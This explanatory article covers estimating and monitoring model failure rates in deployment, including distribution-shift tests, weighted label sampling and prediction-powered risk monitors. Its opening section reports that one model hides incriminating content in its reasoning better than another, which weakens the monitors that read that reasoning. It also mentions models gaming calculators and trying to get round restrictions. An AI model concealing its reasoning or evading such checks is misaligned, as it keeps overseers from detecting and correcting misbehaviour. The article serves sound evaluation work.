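Every rate in these studies is the share of replies that a grader flags. Suppose a behaviour occurs in 10 of 100,000 replies, and the grader catches 90% of these but also wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless replies. The reported rate will be about 19 per 100,000. If a new model halves the true rate, the reported rate falls only to about 14.5. Because the same grader is used for both the prediction and the outcome, the two can agree perfectly even when both are wrong.

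The errors may also differ between models. OpenAI suspects that removing personal details from conversations caused false flags for fabricated facts, perhaps more often for GPT-5.5 than for GPT-5.4. A more serious problem is that many graders rely on the model's written reasoning to judge its intentions. OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning and better able to control what it writes there. Some of Astra's 53% reduction in serious flags could therefore come from misbehaviour that the monitor failed to recognise. OpenAI's other tests, including some that check whether a model tries to get round a restriction, also favoured Astra, so the reduction is probably at least partly real.

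Graders are also less reliable at recognising new kinds of misbehaviour. Over repeated runs on 21 real transcripts that people had labelled as serious, the monitor for GPT-5.5 rated them as serious 97.6% of the time. When OpenAI removed the description of the relevant misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions, the monitor rated fewer than half of serious cases as serious, though it still rated 95% at the next level down or higher. The audit of simulated replies would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, but this is one fairly common behaviour, and the audit was retrospective.

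### WildChat as a public substitute

Outside researchers have no access to ChatGPT's recent conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its creators offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to share their chats. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 write new final replies to 100,000 of these conversations. Predictions from these replies had an average error factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for predictions from OpenAI's recent data. Using WildChat, the researchers correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

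*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the comparison to five models. Predicted and actual rates correlated at 0.65, and 95% of predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the actual rate. GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking on WildChat conversations at a rate similar to the actual rate, although the original conversations predate that behaviour.

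About 67% of the sampled WildChat conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. This makes WildChat a poor substitute for long tasks with tools. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large for six behaviours connected with such tasks as for the rest. That figure is hard to reconcile with their average error factor of 3.6 for all eight kinds of misalignment, which include those six. Their likelihood score was also significantly worse for these behaviours, so the weakness is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

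Outsiders usually cannot read a model's full reasoning. Hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error factor for misalignment from 3.6 to 4.0 and roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty.

Sheahan and Carroll also compared 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, a testing tool from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, the two rankings were almost identical. But an OpenAI model judged the WildChat replies, and Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that it may have favoured OpenAI's models. Agreement between the two tests doesn't establish that either predicts behaviour in use. They checked the predicted rates against real use only for OpenAI's models, and WildChat consists of conversations with older OpenAI models. Other companies would have to check predicted rates against their own usage data before outsiders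 could rely on the WildChat test for those companies' models.

### Failures too rare to appear in the sample

OpenAI says its simulations cannot be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A sample of 200,000 messages has a 37% chance of missing a failure that occurs at that rate. A million simulated conversations would have about a 10% chance of including a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, but a service that handled a billion conversations would produce about 100 such failures.

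One remedy is to sample risky conversations more heavily and then correct for this with importance weights. Suppose the failure occurs only in the riskiest 1% of conversations, and once in 100,000 of those. A developer who simulates a million conversations at their usual frequencies can expect 0.1 failures. If half of the million come from the risky group instead, the developer can expect five. Each risky conversation then gets a weight of 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02, which brings the estimated failure rate back to one in 10 million. This works only if the developer knows which conversations are risky.

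Williams and colleagues suggest this for future versions and cite related studies, including *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a 2025 paper by Jones, Tong and colleagues. Its method estimates the probability that each request would lead the model to produce a given harmful behaviour. Most of these probabilities are tiny, but the largest one in a set of requests grows in a regular pattern as the set grows. Suppose the largest is one in a million among 1,000 requests and one in 100,000 among 10,000. If the pattern continues, one would expect it to be one in 10,000 among 100,000 requests, even if no test reply had been harmful. Jones and colleagues reported successful forecasts for up to about 1,000 times as many requests as they had tested.

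Such an extrapolation assumes that the pattern continues and that future requests come from the same distribution as the tested ones. Williams and colleagues warn that neither heavier sampling nor extrapolation would be enough if a new tool allowed a failure that no old conversation could trigger. Developers still need tests designed to provoke such failures.

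## Testing the assumptions with operating data

OpenAI could check its forecasts only after people had started using the new models. Operating data can test some of the assumptions behind any prediction. Unlabelled inputs are enough to detect a change in P(x), but labelled cases are needed to tell whether P(y|x) has changed or whether the model now makes more errors on the same kind of case.

For the pedestrian detector, the assumed mix of operating conditions is easier to test than the assumed error rates. The expert in the earlier section expected 10% of frames to be at night, but the true share is 30%. About 25 random operating frames with their conditions recorded would usually be enough to tell these two shares apart. Checking whether the night error rate is still 12% requires labelled frames.

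### Two-sample tests

A two-sample test measures how surprising the difference between two samples would be if both came from the same distribution. If each case is a single number, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions:

Z = max_z | F_ref(z) − F_op(z) |.

An image contains thousands of numbers, and tests on that many lose power, so assessors usually compress each image first. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared ways of doing this on MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs altered with noise, rotations or missing classes. The best method overall reduced each image to the classifier's predicted probabilities for the K classes. It ran one test per class and reported a shift if the smallest p-value was below 5% divided by K.

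This method detected 47% of the simulated shifts with 100 operating images and 79% with 10,000. A domain classifier detected 21% and 67% with the same numbers of images. Large shifts were often detectable with 20 images, but slight noise went undetected nine times in ten even with 10,000.

Testing the outputs is justified in theory under label shift, because the distribution of predicted classes changes whenever the class frequencies do, provided the confusion matrix is invertible. Rabanser and colleagues found that the method also worked for many other shifts, for which there is no such guarantee.

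### Harmless alarms and hidden failures

A large enough sample makes almost any difference statistically significant. If one percentage point of the detector's mix moves from day to rain, the change will be clear in 100,000 operating frames, but the error rate rises by only 0.03 points. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) gives the example of a pure-noise input. Shifting its values changes the input distribution but should not make the model worse.

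Rabanser and colleagues found a harmless shift between the standard training and test sets of MNIST. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, and those in the test set are more open and centred. In another dataset, the shift test detected that the operating photographs showed objects from different angles than the training photographs, but the classifier did just as well on them.

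The opposite error, missing a real change, is more dangerous. The new rule for counting scooter riders changes neither the images nor the detector's outputs, so no test on them will detect it.

Two changes can also cancel out in the outputs. Suppose the prevalence of the disease in the diagnostic example rises from 10% to 30%, while a new variant lowers the test's sensitivity from 90% to 43%. The share of positive results stays at 27%, but accuracy falls from 81% to 69%.

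To judge whether a detected shift is harmful, Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling the cases that a domain classifier most confidently assigns to operation and measuring the model's accuracy on them. This needs few labels, but it measures accuracy only on the most unusual cases. For the detector, these would be mostly night frames, with an error rate of about 12%. That is well above the overall operating error rate of 4.9%, and it is not evidence that the detector has become worse at night.

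### Monitors that track harm

Some newer methods try to raise an alarm only when performance falls. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents D3M, which uses disagreement between models. D3M trains a network whose last layer represents a distribution over possible classifiers. For each of many held-out samples, it draws classifiers from this distribution and records the highest rate at which any of them disagrees with the main model. It then does the same on an operating sample and raises an alarm if the result is higher than, say, 95% of the recorded values.

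Nguyen and colleagues report that D3M raised few false alarms under harmless shifts and detected harmful ones about as well as other methods, in tests that included hospital records. D3M's guarantees depend on assumptions about the shift and the true labels. When there is no shift, its false-alarm rate is the chosen 5%. The new rule for scooters would not change any disagreement rate, so D3M would miss it too.

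With some labels, a monitor can track the loss directly. The usual quantity is the running risk, the average of the risks R_1 to R_t in the time steps so far:

R̄_t = (1/t) Σ_s R_s.

According to *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025), a running risk above the risk on the original distribution may mean that the model should go offline for retraining. The monitor compares a lower limit L_t on the running risk with an upper limit U_0 on the original risk, and raises an alarm when

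L_t > U_0 + ε,

where ε is the increase that the operator will tolerate.

The limit L_t must hold at all times simultaneously, because repeated testing makes false alarms more likely. A carmaker that ran a separate 5% test on each month's frames would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. The limits must also be tight enough for the error rates involved. With 20 errors in 1,000 reference frames, Hoeffding's inequality, a common choice, gives U_0 = 5.9% at 95% confidence, while an exact binomial limit gives 2.9%. With the Hoeffding limit, the detector could run at a 4.9% error rate forever without an alarm.

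A running average also responds slowly to change. Suppose the detector's error rate is 2.0% for 200 days and 4.9% from then on, and ε is one percentage point. The running risk passes 3.0% only on the 106th day after the change, even if the monitor records every error. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) instead monitors the risk at each moment and limits the false-alarm rate. Because the method assumes little about future shifts, it can detect a violation but cannot guarantee that none will occur.

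### How many labels a check needs

With the expert's mix, the detector's predicted error rate was 2.7%, but the true rate is 4.9%. Detecting this difference by counting errors alone takes about 500 randomly sampled labelled frames, using a two-sided 5% test with 80% power and a normal approximation. In those frames, the carmaker would expect about 25 errors instead of the predicted 14. With 100 frames, the test would miss the difference at least two-thirds of the time.

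Testing one assumption at a time can take far fewer labels. Suppose the mix is right, but new cameras raise the night error rate from 12% to 20%, so that the overall rate is 7.3% instead of the predicted 4.9%. The carmaker needs about 700 labels to detect this from random frames, but only about 150 if it labels just night frames.

This assumes the old 12% is exact. With only 50 night frames in the reference data, that rate has a standard error of 4.6 points, so the carmaker would first need more labelled night frames from the old cameras. Labelling night frames also does not show whether the detector has become worse by day.

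### Labelling likely failures more often

If a score indicates which cases the model probably gets wrong, the assessor can label more of those cases and reweight the results to correct for the oversampling. Suppose the detector has low confidence in 10% of operating frames and errs on 40% of them, while it errs on 1% of the rest. Weighting each group's error rate by its share of operating frames gives an overall error rate of 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 1% = 4.9%.

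The carmaker labels 70 low-confidence frames and 130 others, and expects to find 28 errors in the first group and about one in the second. Weighting the two error rates by 0.1 and 0.9 gives an estimate with a standard error of about one percentage point, which is about as precise as an estimate from 500 randomly chosen frames. Developers would also have about 29 errors to study, compared with 10 from a random sample of 200 frames.

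More generally, if the assessor draws case i from N operating cases with probability π_i, and z_i is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, an unbiased estimate from n draws is

estimated error = (1/n) Σ_i z_i / (N π_i).

Cases with a low chance of selection get large weights, so a misleading score can make the estimate badly wrong. If the carmaker labelled 190 low-confidence frames and only 10 others, one error among those 10 would add 9 percentage points to the estimated error rate.

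*DeepSample* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2024) compared eight sampling methods on nine image classifiers and two models that predict steering angles, using 50 to 800 labels. The table shows the average number of errors that four of the methods found among 200 labelled images when they used confidence to choose the images.

| How the method chooses images | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
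| At random | 15 | 57 | 78 |
| More from groups in which confidence varies | 38 | 79 | 109 |
| In proportion to low confidence | 70 | 107 | 144 |
| Adaptively, near suspicious images | 81 | 109 | 136 |

The differences in precision were smaller. Six of the eight methods, including random sampling, estimated accuracy about equally well. The adaptive method did worse, and so did one that first chose a group and then an image within it. That second method's estimates jumped whenever it found an image that the classifier had confidently misclassified. Sampling by group was among the three most precise methods in 22 of 24 comparisons, and random sampling was in 12.

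These results suggest that uneven sampling reliably finds errors but often saves few labels. The saving might be larger for a model like the detector, because most of the classifiers in the study were wrong far more often. But the operating images came from the same collections as the training images, and confidence may be a worse guide to errors after a real shift.

A score trained on operating labels could help with that. In *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026) train an "audit model" on a small labelled operating sample to predict whether the deployed model's answer is right. They use its predictions to decide how many possible labels to offer for each case, but an assessor could also use them to choose which cases to label next. Unlike the detector's confidence score, the audit model can learn from the labelled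 sample that the detector is wrong about scooters.

### Correcting an automatic judge

An automatic judge, such as a larger model, can check far more cases than people can, but its mistakes bias the result. Prediction-powered inference averages the judge's verdicts over many unlabelled cases and corrects that average with a small labelled set. If g(x) is the loss according to the judge and ℓ_i the true loss on labelled case i, the estimate from N unlabelled and n labelled cases is

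estimated risk = (1/N) Σ_j g(x'_j) + (1/n) Σ_i [ ℓ_i − g(x_i) ].

This is the doubly robust formula from an earlier section, with all weights equal to 1 and the judge as the loss model. If both sets are random samples of operating data, the estimate is unbiased no matter how inaccurate the judge is.

Suppose a slow, accurate model judges the detector's answers on 10,000 operating frames and marks 5.9% as wrong. People label another 500 frames. On these, the judge marks 32 answers as wrong, but 27 are wrong according to the labels, so the correction to the judge's error rate is −5/500, or −1.0 percentage points. The corrected estimate is 4.9%, compared with 5.4% from the labelled frames alone.

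The gain in precision depends on how often the judge is right about individual frames. If 22 of its 32 flags are correct and it misses five errors, the standard error is 0.8 points, compared with 1.0 using the labels alone. A judge that makes all the same mistakes as the detector would flag nothing and add no precision, but the estimate would stay unbiased.

Multiplying both terms in g by a factor η can improve the estimate further. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, derive the best value as

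η = Cov(ℓ, g) / [ (1 + n/N) Var(g) ].

If the judge's verdicts are unrelated to the errors, η is zero and the estimate depends only on the labels. In the example, η is about 0.64, which gives an estimate of 5.1% and lowers the standard error to 0.7 points, about the same as using 1,000 labels without the judge.

Zhang and colleagues used this estimate in the running-risk monitor, with one labelled and 15 unlabelled cases at each time step. In one experiment, a small language model began receiving harder questions at step 200, and the running risk passed the tolerated level at step 280. Their monitor raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with about step 530 for a monitor that used only the labels. The average alarm step varied with the judge, from 509 for a small model to 450 for GPT-4.1.

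In an experiment with increasingly noisy photographs, the running risk passed the limit at step 600. The monitor that used labels and the judge raised an alarm at about step 760, and the one that used labels alone did so at about step 800. A label-free monitor raised none in the period tested. Both monitors with labels were slow even though they allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, and lowering that chance would delay them further.

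### When the labelled cases come from another distribution

The plain correction fails if the labelled cases are not a random sample of the cases of interest. Suppose the carmaker has 10,000 operating frames in the usual proportions and labels 100 day, 100 rain and 300 night frames. The judge is right on average for day and rain frames, but it marks 15% of night answers as wrong when only 12% are. Overall, it marks 5.8% of answers as wrong.

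The judge counts nine too many errors in the 300 labelled night frames. Averaging this excess over all 500 labelled frames gives a correction of −1.8 points and an estimate of 4.0%. The estimate is too low because night frames make up 60% of the labelled set but only 30% of operation.

*Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (Zou, Witten and Williamson, 2026) fixes this by weighting each labelled case by 1/π(x), where π(x) is its probability of being in the labelled set. For night frames, π(x) is 300/3,000, so each labelled night frame counts as 10. The nine excess flags then represent 90 in 10,000, so the correction is −0.9 points and the estimate is 4.9%.

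If the target is only the unlabelled population, the weight is (1 − π(x)) / π(x), the odds that a case is unlabelled. When the labelled cases are old reference data and the unlabelled ones come from operation, these odds are proportional to the importance weight. Zou and colleagues also extend the method to sensitivity, the false-positive rate and the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a score ranks positive cases above negative ones.

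Both weights require the conditions given earlier for selective labels and also require that every kind of case had some chance of staying unlabelled. If π is unknown, the assessor needs a good model of it.

When the reference data is old, those conditions include the covariate-shift assumption. The correction then takes the judge's errors measured on frames from the old cameras and applies them to frames from the new ones. This can make a prediction more precise, but testing the assumption requires fresh labels from operating data.

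### When to replace an estimated distribution

An estimate of the operating mix becomes outdated as use changes. Including older cases reduces sampling error but pulls the estimate toward past conditions, so the best time window depends on how fast the mix changes. Suppose the carmaker collects 400 independent frames a month and the night share is near 30%. If that share rises by five percentage points a month, averaging over about three weeks gives the smallest total error. If it rises by one point a month, the best window is about two months.

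Recent data can mislead when the change is seasonal. If night makes up 20% of frames in June and 40% in December, the detector's overall error rate rises from 3.9% to 5.9%, even though its error rate in each condition stays the same. A June sample would therefore underestimate December's error rate, and last December's mix would give a better prediction. The carmaker can't tell from one past winter how much winters vary, so it should also compare a new sample with the old mix as the season begins.

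A monitor may also need updating after a harmless shift. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (2026) tested a monitor that requests more labels when the inputs look unusual. After a harmless shift, the new inputs continued to look unusual, so the monitor kept requesting almost every label. A variant replaced its reference for normal inputs once the labels gave enough evidence that the risk was below the limit. Its request rate eventually fell below 1%, and in the cases tested it raised alarms for harmful shifts at the same times as the original monitor.

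That variant kept its accumulated evidence of harm when it updated the inputs, which matters when changes are slow. If the carmaker also reset the acceptable error rate at each update, the detector's error rate could rise from 2% to 5% in small steps without any single step causing concern.

A new system can also change its own inputs. Suppose an update halves the detector's night error rate to 6%. With the old mix, the predicted overall error rate is 3.1%. But if drivers drive more at night because they trust the new version, and night frames rise from 30% to 50% of the total, the overall rate is 3.9%. Zhou and colleagues note that in fraud detection, criminals keep changing their tactics to avoid being caught, so the cases the model handles well tend to become rarer.

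A sample taken before the update can't show how drivers will respond to it. The carmaker could release the update to a small, randomly chosen group of cars and estimate the new mix from their journeys. It would still have to repeat the estimate later, because drivers may take months to change their habits.

The system can also affect which cases get labels. If cars save only the frames in which the detector reports a pedestrian, the labelled set will contain false alarms but no missed pedestrians. Saving a small random share of all frames avoids this, and the carmaker can use the same frames to update the mix.
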